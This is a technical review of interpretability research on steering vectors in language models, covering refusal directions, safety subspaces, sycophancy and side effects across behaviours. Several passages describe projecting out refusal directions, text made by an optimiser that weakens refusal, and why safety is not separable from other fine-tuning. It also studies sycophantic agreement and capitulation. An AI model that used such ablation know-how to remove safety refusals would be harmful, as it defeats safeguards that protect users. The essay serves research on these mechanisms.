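The equalities can hold only approximately. If an activation has a cosine of 0.2 with v, removing v shortens it by 2% and slightly raises its cosine with r. In practice, the researchers penalised the squared differences between the cosines over the first 90% of the layers.

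They found several directions that nearly satisfied the condition and still affected refusal. Each was independent of the difference-in-means vector and of all the directions found before it. Later directions had weaker effects, but these were still well above the effects of random vectors. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several directions together affected refusal more than removing one, though each additional direction added less. Removing several difference-in-means vectors taken from different layers did not produce a similar increase. These results are better evidence that the directions contribute separately to refusal than the existence of a cone is.

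It is still unclear how much the model ordinarily uses these directions. The researchers showed that text produced by an optimiser could weaken one of them, but such text is not typical input. They also trained all the directions towards the same target responses, which they say may have limited how distinct the mechanisms could be.

Representational independence is useful for steering but incomplete. It concerns how strongly the model expresses a direction, not how the model behaves, and both directions here affect refusal. The experiments tested removing directions on harmful instructions, and the result might differ for other prompts or if a long vector were added to the activations instead.

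### Different reasons for refusing

Models also refuse requests that are unclear, that exceed their abilities or that treat them as human. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, the cosines between them were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. Yet adding any of the 11 vectors had much the same effect, making the model refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones, in similar proportions. The choice of vector mainly affected the wording of the refusals. For example, the model stressed that it is not human with one vector and said that it didn't understand with another.

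We can learn little about refusal from the typical cosine of about 0.5, because for most categories Joad and colleagues subtracted the average activation for harmless prompts drawn from one shared pool. If the average activations for two categories and for the harmless prompts are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle. The two difference vectors then meet at 60°, which gives a cosine of 0.5 even if the categories have nothing special in common.

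Sparse autoencoder features provide better evidence for a shared core. A small set of features was active across the refusal categories, and many others were specific to one or a few. Steering with the refusal features reproduced the general increase in refusal, while random features had much weaker effects. But the vectors' effects are similar partly because the model refused almost everything at the highest steering strengths.

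Removing a direction revealed more differences than adding one. Projecting out the safety direction left many other refusals in place, while projecting out a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories had a broader effect. A model can therefore have one easy way to increase refusal and several components that sustain it.

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports that in Gemma-2-9B-IT, the directions for refusing harmful requests and for self-reference refusals have a cosine of 0.252, or an angle of about 75°. Removing features aligned with one direction mainly reduced the corresponding kind of refusal. The smaller Gemma-2 model had a similar angle. Directions can therefore have fairly separate effects without being perpendicular, even though the perpendicular directions discussed earlier weakened each other.

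Some reasons for not answering have more closely aligned directions than others. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) examined three reasons in Qwen3-4B: an ambiguous question, missing knowledge and safety. The most effective directions for ambiguity and missing knowledge had a cosine similarity of only 0.163. The directions for missing knowledge and safety were more closely aligned in the middle layers, and intervening on one also affected the other.

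### How many dimensions are enough

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (October 2026), Wang, Miehling and colleagues define the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of dimensions that can reliably control it. They collected 200 pairs of texts, subtracted the activations within each pair and extracted subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions from the differences. They then tested whether adding vectors from a subspace induced refusal and whether projecting the subspace out suppressed it.

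Their score is the share of responses that change as intended and remain coherent. Without the requirement of coherence, a model reduced to gibberish would count as having stopped refusing. A behaviour has dimensionality t if

S(1) ≤ S(2) ≤ … ≤ S(t) and S(k) ≈ S(t) for every k above t

where S(k) is the score with k dimensions. The condition must hold for both adding and removing. If the scores with one, two, three and five dimensions were 40%, 70%, 95% and 96%, for instance, three dimensions would be sufficient and the score would then have saturated. Scores stuck at 20% would also be flat, but they would not indicate sufficiency, because the behaviour would not be under control.

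For refusal that comes from safety training, the pairs consisted of harmful and harmless prompts. One dimension was enough in both models tested, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and further dimensions added little. This agrees with Arditi and colleagues. It doesn't contradict the five-dimensional cones, because steering dimensionality is the smallest number of directions that suffices, and a cone contains many directions that each suffice alone.

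Wang and colleagues also report that several distinct directions worked equally well. They extracted the subspaces by clustering the differences and taking the cluster centres, by singular value decomposition (SVD), and by PCA. All three methods gave effective directions in Qwen, but only clustering and SVD did in Llama.

PCA's failure in Llama is unsurprising. Suppose half of the differences are (5, 1) and half are (5, −1). A single cluster centre and the leading direction from SVD both point along (1, 0). PCA first subtracts the average, (5, 0), which leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so it returns a direction perpendicular to the average difference. Clustering and SVD may therefore have found nearly the same vector. PCA's success in Qwen is more interesting evidence for distinct directions, although Wang and colleagues do not report the angles between them.

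To study refusal in general contexts, they paired each harmless question with a refusing answer and with an affirmative one. Even five dimensions did not give reliable control in either model. In Llama, the effect of adding vectors from the clustering method levelled off after three dimensions, and removing the subspace did not suppress refusal. In Qwen, removing it changed how often the model refused but made many responses incoherent. Removing the safety subspace did little to suppress general refusal in either model. Joad and colleagues found much the same when they removed their safety direction.

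These results do not establish that general refusal needs more than five dimensions. The definition refers to the smallest subspace that works, but the experiments tested only subspaces found by three methods, and a gradient search might find a better one. The vectors also came from the last token of a finished answer, so they may represent text that already contains a refusal more than the decision to refuse. The test prompts told the model to refuse everything, which also involves following instructions. With 50 prompts per setting, scores near 50% have a standard error of up to 7 percentage points, so small differences between dimensions are hard to interpret.

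### Does safety have a subspace of its own?

Some methods for protecting a model during fine-tuning assume that safety occupies its own subspace, which developers could leave untouched while training the model on something else. Real updates to the weights are not random, but *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) sets out why unrelated fine-tuning might be harmless if they were, because a random direction in a huge space would be nearly perpendicular to any small safety subspace.

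Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such a subspace in five Llama and Qwen models. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version and took the main directions of the difference as the candidate subspace. They also repeated the tests with models they had trained specifically for safety. They then fine-tuned models on mathematics problems or on harmful examples and measured how much of each update lay inside the candidate:

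energy kept = ‖PΔ‖² / ‖Δ‖²

Here Δ is the matrix of weight changes, P is the projection onto the candidate subspace, and ‖Δ‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The energy kept was similar for the harmful and mathematical updates, and similar again when random directions replaced the candidate ones. A subspace specific to safety should contain more of the harmful update than of the mathematical one.

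The candidate directions affected both mathematical and harmful training more than random directions did. In Qwen-2.5 1.5B, the aligned model solved 47% of the mathematics problems. Keeping only the part of the mathematical update along the top quarter of the candidate directions raised this to 53%, compared with 50% for random directions. The same directions also strengthened the effect of harmful training. When Ponkshe and colleagues trained on a mixture of mathematics and harmful examples and removed the candidate directions from the update, harmfulness and mathematical skill fell together.

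They might have chosen the wrong candidate subspace, so they also compared the updates directly. For each update, they took the fewest directions that held a given share of its energy. They then computed the same overlap score that Shai and colleagues used for the five factors. The random baseline was, as usual, the larger dimension divided by d. Every pair of updates overlapped more than expected by chance, and the mathematical and harmful updates overlapped most. If safety had its own subspace, the alignment and harmful updates should have overlapped most, because both change safety, though in opposite directions.

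Ponkshe and colleagues applied the same score to activations, using 5,000 mathematics prompts and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts. The two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with the mathematics prompts. They conclude that safety has no distinct linear subspace in activations either.

The evidence from activations is weaker than the evidence from weights, because the overlap can be large even when one direction separates the two sets perfectly. Suppose all harmful prompts give the activation (10, 1) and all harmless ones give (10, −1). The main direction of each set is close to the first axis, and the overlap between them is 0.96. Yet the second coordinate perfectly separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the difference in means lies along the second axis. The overlap is high because both sets share a large offset, and the procedure Ponkshe and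 colleagues describe does not subtract the average activation first.

Their results are therefore compatible with successful steering, as they explain in an appendix. Steering experiments show that a direction strongly affects refusal in one fixed model on certain prompts, but they do not show whether it also affects other behaviours or keeps its role after further training. A vector that controls refusal is specific to refusal only if its inner product with every other behaviour's readout direction is close to zero.

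The drop in TruthfulQA scores is a small example of a refusal vector failing this condition. The drop was about 40% smaller on average with the directions that Wollschläger and colleagues trained to limit side effects, so a side effect of one refusal vector may come from the choice of vector rather than from refusal itself. To show that a direction is reserved for refusal, one would have to steer along it and measure many other behaviours, then fine-tune the model on something unrelated and repeat the test.

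## Sycophancy and whether a behaviour has one direction

Refusals are fairly easy to recognise, so researchers mostly agree on what a refusal vector should change. "Sycophancy" is a looser term that covers repeating a user's false claim, flattering the user and abandoning a correct answer when the user objects. A model could do any of these without the others, so a single sycophancy vector may be an average over several behaviours.

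### Agreement and praise

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compares three behaviours. Sycophantic agreement is repeating a user's false claim when the model can give the right answer, and genuine agreement is repeating a true one. Sycophantic praise is flattering the user, whether or not the model agrees with them. If a user believes that 18 − 12 is 5, a model that calls the user brilliant and answers 5 shows both sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise.

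The researchers built their examples from arithmetic problems and eight sets of simple statements, such as which country a city is in. The examples combine true and false claims, agreement and disagreement, and answers with and without praise. To make the praise clearly undeserved, the researchers introduced the user as a mathematics professor. They kept only the questions that the model answered correctly in at least 40 of 50 attempts when the user had expressed no opinion, because a model that repeats a falsehood out of ignorance is not being sycophantic.

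Each behaviour's direction is the main direction shared by nine difference-in-means vectors, one per dataset, computed from the activation at the end of the answer. In Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the directions for the two kinds of agreement had a cosine of about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10, which fell to about 0.07 by layer 25 and partly recovered from layer 30. The direction for praise had a cosine below 0.2 with both in all layers. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

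A cosine of 0.07 suggests two separate mechanisms, but two shared features could produce it as well. Suppose a layer represents agreement with the user along one axis and the truth of the model's answer along another. The average activation is then (1, −t) for agreeing with a false claim, (1, t) for agreeing with a true one, (−1, t) for correcting a false claim and (−1, −t) for wrongly rejecting a true one. If we subtract the average of the other three cases, the vector for sycophantic agreement is proportional to (1, −t) and the vector for genuine agreement to (1, t). Their cosine is

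(1 − t²) / (1 + t²)

which is 0.99 for t = 0.07 and 0.07 for t = 0.93. The two directions would therefore separate if the middle layers simply added information about truth to an existing agreement signal. The vectors would be almost perpendicular, yet each would be a mixture of the same two features.

### What the steering test could detect

Vennemeyer and colleagues then added each vector to one layer at a time and measured all three behaviours. The table gives the average change over all layers, in percentage points.

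| Model | Vector | Change in its own behaviour | Largest change in another behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
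| Qwen3-4B | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |

The side effects are small, but the test had little room to detect large ones between the two kinds of agreement. Because the questions were filtered, the unsteered model already agreed with all the true claims and almost none of the false ones. A vector that made the model more agreeable in general would raise sycophantic agreement but could not raise genuine agreement any further. The researchers steered genuine agreement only downwards, and a vector that made the model less agreeable would lower it but could barely lower sycophantic agreement, which was already near zero. A single agreement direction, used with opposite signs, would therefore look like two independent ones. The results for praise are more convincing because agreement with false claims had room to rise when the researchers steered praise.

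A harder test, which left room for both kinds of agreement to change, used TruthfulQA questions to which a user had suggested an answer. Without steering, 49.8% of Qwen3-30B's outputs agreed with misinformation and 6.2% agreed with true claims. Adding the vector for sycophantic agreement raised agreement with misinformation by 2.9 points and agreement with true claims by 0.1. Adding the vector for genuine agreement raised agreement with misinformation by 0.9 points and agreement with true claims by 2.9. These effects are small, but a single agreement direction would not produce this pattern.

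Pushing an activation along (1, −1) in the two shared features, agreement and truth, favours both agreement and falsehood. These effects reinforce each other when the user's claim is false and cancel when it is true, so engineers may be able to steer sycophantic agreement selectively even if the model has no separate mechanism for it. Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that reducing one form of sycophancy need not reduce the others, which holds whether or not the model has such a mechanism.

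### No usable direction for giving in

Vennemeyer and colleagues' vectors, like those for general refusal, come from finished answers and may not capture the decision itself. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, looked for a direction just before the model answers. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B answered trivia questions, received one of four scripted objections, such as asking whether the model was sure or appealing to expertise, and answered again. After a correct first answer, the models switched to a wrong one in 41.8% and 43.1% of cases. After a wrong first answer, the same objections led them to the right one in only 12.5% and 14.0%.

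To find the direction, the researchers used questions on which a model gave in to some objections and held firm against others. For each question, they subtracted the average activation for holding firm from the average for giving in. They then averaged these differences over 48 questions for Qwen and 40 for Llama. Comparing cases within a question keeps the question's topic out of the direction.

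They scored the vector by its AUROC, the probability that a random case of giving in lies further along it than a random case of holding firm. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In a pilot with 26 cases of each kind, Qwen's vector scored 0.81, which looks like a success. But the researchers had computed the vector from the same cases, and a difference in means always separates its own data to some extent, because each case pulls its group's average towards itself. With meaningless labels and n independent cases in each group, the score would be roughly

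Φ(√(PR/n))

where PR is the participation ratio of the activations and Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. A participation ratio of 20 gives 0.81 for the pilot and 0.63 for Qwen's full sample of 355 cases, where the actual score was 0.62. The cases were not fully independent, so this is only a rough calculation, but it shows that labels with no meaning could have produced both scores.

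The validation had four parts:

1. **Hold out whole questions.** Cases from one question share most of their text, so the researchers tested each question with a vector computed from the others.
2. **Shuffle the labels.** They shuffled the labels within each question 20 times and repeated the whole procedure. The real score had to exceed the shuffled average by two standard deviations.
3. **Look for a direction that must exist.** They used the same procedure to detect whether a prompt contained an objection at all.
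4. **Fix the pass mark in advance.** They required an AUROC of at least 0.70.

| Score | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Same cases used for computing and testing | 0.623 | 0.708 |
| Held-out questions, best layer | 0.582 | 0.548 |
| Threshold from shuffled labels | 0.574 | 0.581 |
| Presence of an objection, held-out questions | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Both models failed the test. Qwen's score is slightly above the shuffled threshold, but it is the best of 28 layers. The shuffled scores averaged 0.504, which suggests that they were not selected the same way. The control direction is very easy to find because an objection changes the length and format of the prompt. Finding it confirms that the procedure works, but not that 40 questions are enough to reveal a subtle direction.

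This result does not contradict the directions that Vennemeyer and colleagues found in larger models, using completed answers. It covers only two small models, one token position and one way of computing a vector. The last token of the prompt may also be too early to measure, if the model's answer is determined only after it has written an apology or another opening.

### Decoding and steering

Aamir and Bin Adil treated successful decoding as a precondition for steering, so they ran no steering experiment after the test failed. Passing the test would not have guaranteed that steering worked. They cite earlier research in which probes could detect sycophancy in the residual stream. Steering along the probes' directions had little effect in that research, but changing a few attention heads worked. The later layers apparently hardly respond to the difference the probes detect.

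*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives a geometric example of the same gap. Suppose the activation for a concept of strength t is

(t, cos t, sin t)

which traces a helix. The first coordinate always gives t exactly. Now take the activation for t = 0, which is (0, 1, 0), and add π to its first coordinate. The result, (π, 1, 0), reads as t = π, but the model's own activation for that value is (π, −1, 0). The steered activation is two units away from anything the model would normally produce for that value, and the later layers may not treat the two alike.

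Failing the test doesn't rule out steering either, because later layers can respond strongly to directions in which activations hardly vary. Researchers can also find useful vectors without comparing sycophantic answers with honest ones.

### Sceptics, judges and devil's advocates

In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) took steering vectors from a published library of roles. Each role vector is the model's average activation while it plays a role, such as a judge, minus its average as the default assistant. For comparison, they computed an ordinary sycophancy vector from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers. They scaled all the vectors to length one. They added the vectors for the three critical roles and subtracted the sycophancy vector, using the same strength for each.

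They tested Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B on 300 philosophical questions, each with a user's opinion and two possible answers. The main measure was the log-odds of the answer that matched the user's opinion. The table gives the change in these log-odds and the change, in percentage points, in how often the model chose that answer.

| Vector | Gemma, log-odds | Gemma, answers | Qwen, log-odds | Qwen, answers |
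|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, subtracted | −0.88 | −8.9 | −1.97 | −20.9 |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −9.6 | −1.82 | −18.1 |
| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 | −2.27 | −16.6 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 | −1.70 | −4.4 |
| Average of ten random vectors | −0.15 | +3.0 | −0.76 | −1.6 |

Averaged over the three roles, the role vectors changed the log-odds by 68% as much as the sycophancy vector did in Gemma and 98% as much in Qwen. For actual answers, the figures were about 103% and 62%, so the model with the closer match depends on the measure. Random vectors also reduced Qwen's log-odds, with a standard deviation of 0.91 between vectors, and the role vectors' effects were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the random average. In Gemma they were 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations beyond it, so the Gemma results are better evidence that these particular directions matter.

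The cosine between each role vector and the sycophancy vector was below 0.17 in absolute value, so the overlap is unlikely to explain the effect. In Gemma, the critical roles' cosines were zero or positive, so the overlap should have made the model slightly more sycophantic. In Qwen, they were negative but no larger than about 0.11 in absolute value. If the response is proportional, the overlap accounts for at most 11% of the sycophancy vector's effect, or about 0.2 of a reduction of 1.7 to 2.3. Kelkar and colleagues caution that a small component can have a large influence, and they do not attribute the effect to either the overlap or the part of the role vector perpendicular to the sycophancy vector. To first order, though, most of the effect has to come from the perpendicular part.

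A large cosine between two vectors did not reliably predict similar effects either. In Gemma, the Judge and Peacekeeper vectors had a cosine of 0.65, yet adding Judge lowered the log-odds by 0.56 and adding Peacekeeper lowered them by only 0.05. The role names were also unreliable guides to a vector's effect. Steering towards Scientist reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but in Qwen the researchers had to steer away from Scientist to reduce it.

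Reducing agreement could also make a model reject true statements. Kelkar and colleagues checked this in Qwen with eight true and eight false claims, and the model gave the correct fact every time under both Skeptic and Judge. Sixteen claims are too few to rule out the problem, and the check did not cover whether the model would still accept a correction.

### Giving in and learning from evidence

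*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models that resist pressure still accept corrections. It distinguishes unsupported yielding, where a model drops a correct answer because the user disagrees, from rational updating, where it corrects a wrong answer after seeing evidence. The tests used four datasets and four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The evidence was either a reference note or the same note presented as the user's opinion.

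The researchers first fine-tuned the models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers that rewarded holding firm. In the two Llama models and Gemma, the training reduced yielding in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, but in nine of them it also reduced updating on at least one kind of evidence. The worst case was Llama-3.1-8B on a fact-checking dataset, where yielding fell by 32.9 percentage points and updating from a reference note fell by 53.7. Qwen3-8B rarely yielded before the training, which did not make it yield less.

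The trade-off does not always occur. On questions about little-known people and things, the same Llama model yielded 41.9 points less and updated about 10 points more. Training for both goals at once helped, but in seven of the 16 combinations it did not improve both.

To explain the trade-off, Ma and colleagues looked for components shared by yielding and updating. On TruthfulQA, they ranked neurons by their influence on each behaviour, and 32 to 45 of the top 50 were the same for both. The vectors for the two behaviours had a cosine similarity of around 0.6, ranging from 0.40 to 0.84 across models and datasets.

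The cosine is weaker evidence than it seems. The yielding vector is the average activation after a user objects minus the average with no second message. It covers every question the model first answered correctly, including those on which it held firm, so it represents receiving an objection more than giving in to one, much like the control direction that Aamir and Bin Adil detected perfectly. The updating vector replaces the objection with evidence and uses the same kind of baseline, so both vectors include whatever any second message adds. As with the categories of refusal, three averages equally distant from one another would give a cosine of 0.5. The training results are better evidence of a trade-off because they do not depend on these vectors.

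Ma and colleagues also ran a small steering trial on TruthfulQA. They tested 36 settings with and without a correction that removed each vector's component along the other. They counted a setting as selective if both updating scores rose and yielding did not. Five settings were selective without the correction and ten with it. By chance, we would expect four or five if the three scores rose or fell independently, and nine if the two updating scores always moved together. The improvement is thus hard to distinguish from chance, and Gemma's best result came from the uncorrected vectors.

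The correction also does less than one might expect when both vectors are in use. If the original vectors have a cosine of c, the corrected ones have a cosine of −c, because each is perpendicular only to the other's original version. Let y and u be the yielding and updating vectors, scaled to length one. Subtracting the corrected y from the corrected u gives

(u − cy) − (y − cu) = (1 + c)(u − y)

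which points the same way as u − y. Equal steering against yielding and towards updating would therefore have the same direction with or without the correction, and only its strength would change.

### When paired differences point the same way

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a thesis that extends *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested two signs that might show in advance whether a behaviour has a direction worth steering. The experiments used Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 datasets, each with 1,000 two-choice questions about one behaviour, such as preferring 10 dollars now to 100 dollars in a week.

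For each of 250 questions per dataset, Braun subtracted the activation with the opposite answer from the activation with the answer that matched the behaviour. The average of these differences is the usual difference-in-means vector. This vector moved the model away from the intended behaviour on about a third of the test questions, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

The first sign is directional agreement, the average cosine between the individual differences and the steering vector. The second is how well the two classes of activation separate along that vector:

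d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²)/2)

Here m₊ and m₋ are the average positions of the two classes along the vector, and s₊² and s₋² are their variances. Across the datasets, both measures had statistically significant rank correlations with the size of the steering effect and with the share of questions on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

Two sets of three differences show how disagreement weakens a steering vector. Every difference has a length of 5.

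| Differences | Their mean | Cosines with the mean | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0), (4, 3), (4, −3) | (4.33, 0) | 1, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.87 |
| (5, 0), (3, 4), (−3, −4) | (1.67, 0) | 1, 0.6, −0.6 | 0.33 |

In the second set, two differences cancel and the mean shrinks to a third of their length. The mean has a negative cosine with the last difference, so adding it would probably move that example away from the behaviour. When all the differences are equally long, their average cosine with the mean is the length of the mean divided by the length of a single difference. Braun found that the individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and over four times as long in the least steerable ones. If the differences within each dataset were roughly equal in length, the average cosine was about 0.5 in the most steerable datasets and below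 0.25 in the least steerable ones.

Part of the correlation with effect size is automatic. Braun added the vectors at their original lengths, so datasets with more disagreement, which had shorter vectors, received a weaker push. The correlation with the share of questions that moved the wrong way is more informative, since weakening a push does not normally reverse it.

Braun also found that a more flexible classifier completely separated the two classes even in datasets that were hard to steer. This is weak evidence for another case of decoding without steering, because it has the same flaw as the pilot score for giving in. The classifier was fitted and tested on the same 1,000 activations, and in 4,096 dimensions a linear classifier can generally separate that many points whatever their labels.

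Low directional agreement can have several causes. Braun's explanation is that one straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents some behaviours. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) points out that unwanted differences between the examples can contaminate a vector even if the concept itself is linear. In Braun's experiments, vectors from seven types of prompt tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets, which suggests that the cause lies mainly in how the model represents the behaviour.

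The similarity between steering vectors also depends on the token position at which they are measured. Vennemeyer and colleagues compared steering vectors from arithmetic with vectors from general factual claims in Llama-3.3-70B. The cosine between the two was 0.68 at the last token of the answer and −0.12 two tokens earlier.

### Directions that hold only locally

The differences may also disagree because the right direction changes from one activation to another. Suppose the strength of a concept corresponds to an angle on a circle. A small increase in the angle moves the activation upwards at the rightmost point of the circle and downwards at the leftmost. Equal increases starting from 0°, 120° and 240° produce steps that average to zero, although each step strengthens the concept. Adding a fixed upward vector would strengthen the concept on the right side of the circle and weaken it on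 the left.

*Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a study of image generators, therefore uses a steering vector that depends on the current activation. The method learns a curve γ, finds the activation's position z on it and adds

γ(z + α) − γ(z)

where α is the steering strength. If the curve is straight, this reduces to adding the same vector everywhere.

*How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to separate straight features from curved ones. The tangent space at an activation contains the directions in which it can move slightly and remain an activation the model would naturally produce. If a feature lies along a fixed direction from the origin, making it stronger or weaker moves the activation along that direction, so the feature's contribution lies in the tangent space. If the feature instead lies on a circle around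 the origin, its contribution is perpendicular to the tangent. Projecting an activation onto its tangent space should therefore keep straight features and remove circular ones.

They tested this on a small network that did two tasks. It added numbers modulo 53, which it represented with two circles, and it reproduced a list of eight numbers, which it stored linearly. Keeping only the tangent part preserved the list but made the addition no better than guessing. Keeping only the perpendicular part preserved the addition but not the list.

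Mackey and colleagues measured how well a linear readout could recover information from the tangent and perpendicular parts of activations in three language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. In Qwen-2.5 7B, the tangent part was better than the full activation on five of six tasks and about equal on the other. The main exceptions were in arithmetic, where the perpendicular part worked better in OLMo-2 7B and neither part matched the full activation in LLaMA-3.2 3B. So most of the readable information seems to lie in the tangent part, which is locally straight, and curvature matters more for some tasks than for others. They did not test sycophancy or try to steer a behaviour.

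It is therefore unclear whether sycophancy has local directions, but Braun's measure could be used to investigate this. One could group the example pairs by topic and by the kind of pressure the user applies, then compute directional agreement within each group and across all pairs. High agreement within groups but low agreement overall would suggest several local directions, or several behaviours that share a name. Low agreement even within groups would suggest that adding a fixed vector is a poor way to steer sycophancy.

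## Side effects across dozens of behaviours

The sycophancy experiments steered a few behaviours and measured a few others, and with so few pairs it is hard to tell whether steering vectors closer to perpendicular cause smaller side effects. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark covering nine areas of safety, reports that interventions on one safety behaviour routinely affect others. Ong and colleagues measured side effects among 67 behaviours and compared each side effect with the angle between the two behaviours' steering vectors.

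### Steering one behaviour and scoring the rest

The 67 behaviours include asking clarifying questions, using analogies, making small code changes, showing empathy and refusing borderline requests. For each one, the researchers computed a difference-in-means vector from about 50 pairs of prompts. They used three models, Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, and steered each at a single layer near the middle.

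A side effect can appear only if the prompt gives the model a chance to show the affected behaviour. A model has little reason to refuse a request for a short story, for instance. The researchers therefore used 96 prompts from six sets, which included ambiguous requests, coding problems, angry customers and borderline-harmful questions. For each prompt, they generated four answers at each of five steering strengths, limiting the range for each vector to keep the text coherent. Another model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4.

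They then fitted a straight line to the scores for each prompt and averaged the slopes:

side effect of A on B = (average slope of B's score) × (width of A's range of strengths)

Suppose A's strength runs from −0.04 to 0.04 and B's score rises by 5 points per unit of strength. The side effect is 5 × 0.08, or 0.4 points, from the strongest suppression of A to its strongest amplification. Going from the unsteered model to full amplification would raise B's score by about 0.2 points.

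The results form a cross-effect matrix with one row per steered behaviour and one column per measured behaviour. Some behaviours have no row in the main analysis because their steering vectors did not reliably change them. The matrix records the effect of steering behaviour A on behaviour B separately from the effect of steering B on A.

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
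| Behaviours with a working vector | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Pairs tested | 3,432 | 3,432 | 3,102 |
| Pairs with a significant side effect | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Median size of a significant side effect, in points | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Variance in side effects explained by the cosine | 6% | 1% | 19% |
| Variance explained by the best of five similarity measures | 22% | 23% | 19% |

Each vector had about 22 to 33 side effects on average. Most were modest, but a few were large. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised initiative by 1.09 points, and steering towards minimal answers lowered the use of examples by 0.92.

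Several checks suggest that the side effects are real. Random vectors changed the scores by only about 0.007 points in a small test, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. Matrices computed from separate halves of the prompts ranked the side effects similarly, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.86. A second judge from another model family agreed closely with the first. It is less certain that the scores measure the behaviours they are named after. When one of the researchers rated answers for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, the researcher's ranking and the judge's met the required correlation of 0.70 for only four behaviours.

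One pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in each matrix. At one end, the model volunteers suggestions, examples and background, and at the other it gives short, punchy answers. The pattern is not just a result of overlapping definitions, since the strongest pattern in the scores of unsteered answers explains at most 10% of their variance. It also remained after the researchers corrected the scores for answer length. Many side effects therefore seem to come from a shared change in how much the model elaborates. But around half of the significant side effects lie mostly outside this pattern, as do most of the effects on the core safety behaviours in the Gemma models.

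### Side effects with opposite signs

When steering behaviour A changed behaviour B and steering B also changed A, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of pairs. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. These reversals are unlikely to be noise, because when Ong and colleagues split the prompts into random halves 200 times, on average 95% to 100% of the reversed pairs kept both signs in both halves.

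Perpendicular steering vectors do not prevent this, as the earlier two-dimensional example showed. A similar example suggests how it might happen here. Let the steering vectors be v_A = (1, 0) for thoroughness and v_B = (0, 1) for disclosing uncertainty, and let the readout directions be g_A = (1, −0.5) and g_B = (0.5, 1). The inner products give these changes:

| Vector added | Change in thoroughness | Change in uncertainty disclosure |
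|---|---|---|
| v_A = (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |
| v_B = (0, 1) | −0.5 | 1 |

Each vector raises its own behaviour by 1, but v_A also raises behaviour B, and v_B lowers behaviour A. The readout directions are perpendicular to each other as well, since 1 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.

We can also write g_B as 0.5g_A + (0, 1.25). This splits uncertainty disclosure into two components, one that rises with thoroughness and one that is separate. Adding v_A raises the first component. Adding v_B lowers thoroughness by 0.5, which lowers the first component by 0.25, but it raises the second by 1.25. The numbers are invented, but something similar may happen in Gemma. A more thorough answer has room for more caveats, while a model steered towards caveats may give them instead of substance.

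A cosine is symmetric, so it cannot represent such a reversal, even after whitening. Ong and colleagues correctly present this asymmetry as a fundamental limit on similarity measures, but it only partly explains why these measures fail. A symmetric measure could still give the right sign for every pair that does not reverse and for one direction of each pair that does, which would make 87% to 91% of the signs correct. By squared size, about 60% of the cross-effect matrix is symmetric, far more than the 23% that the best similarity measure explained.

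*A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* reports similar asymmetries from removing subspaces instead of adding vectors. The main experiment used five categories of request that a model might refuse, including copyright violations, deception and explicit sexual content. The researchers removed a two-dimensional subspace for one category and measured the change in the log-odds of refusal for the others. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the deception subspace strongly affected refusals of sexual content, but removing the sexual-content subspace had little effect on refusals of deception.

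In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the average side effect on another category was 91% to 96% as large as the effect on the target category. Random subspaces had effects 147 to 319 times smaller. Such large side effects are unsurprising because every category ends in the same choice between refusing and complying.

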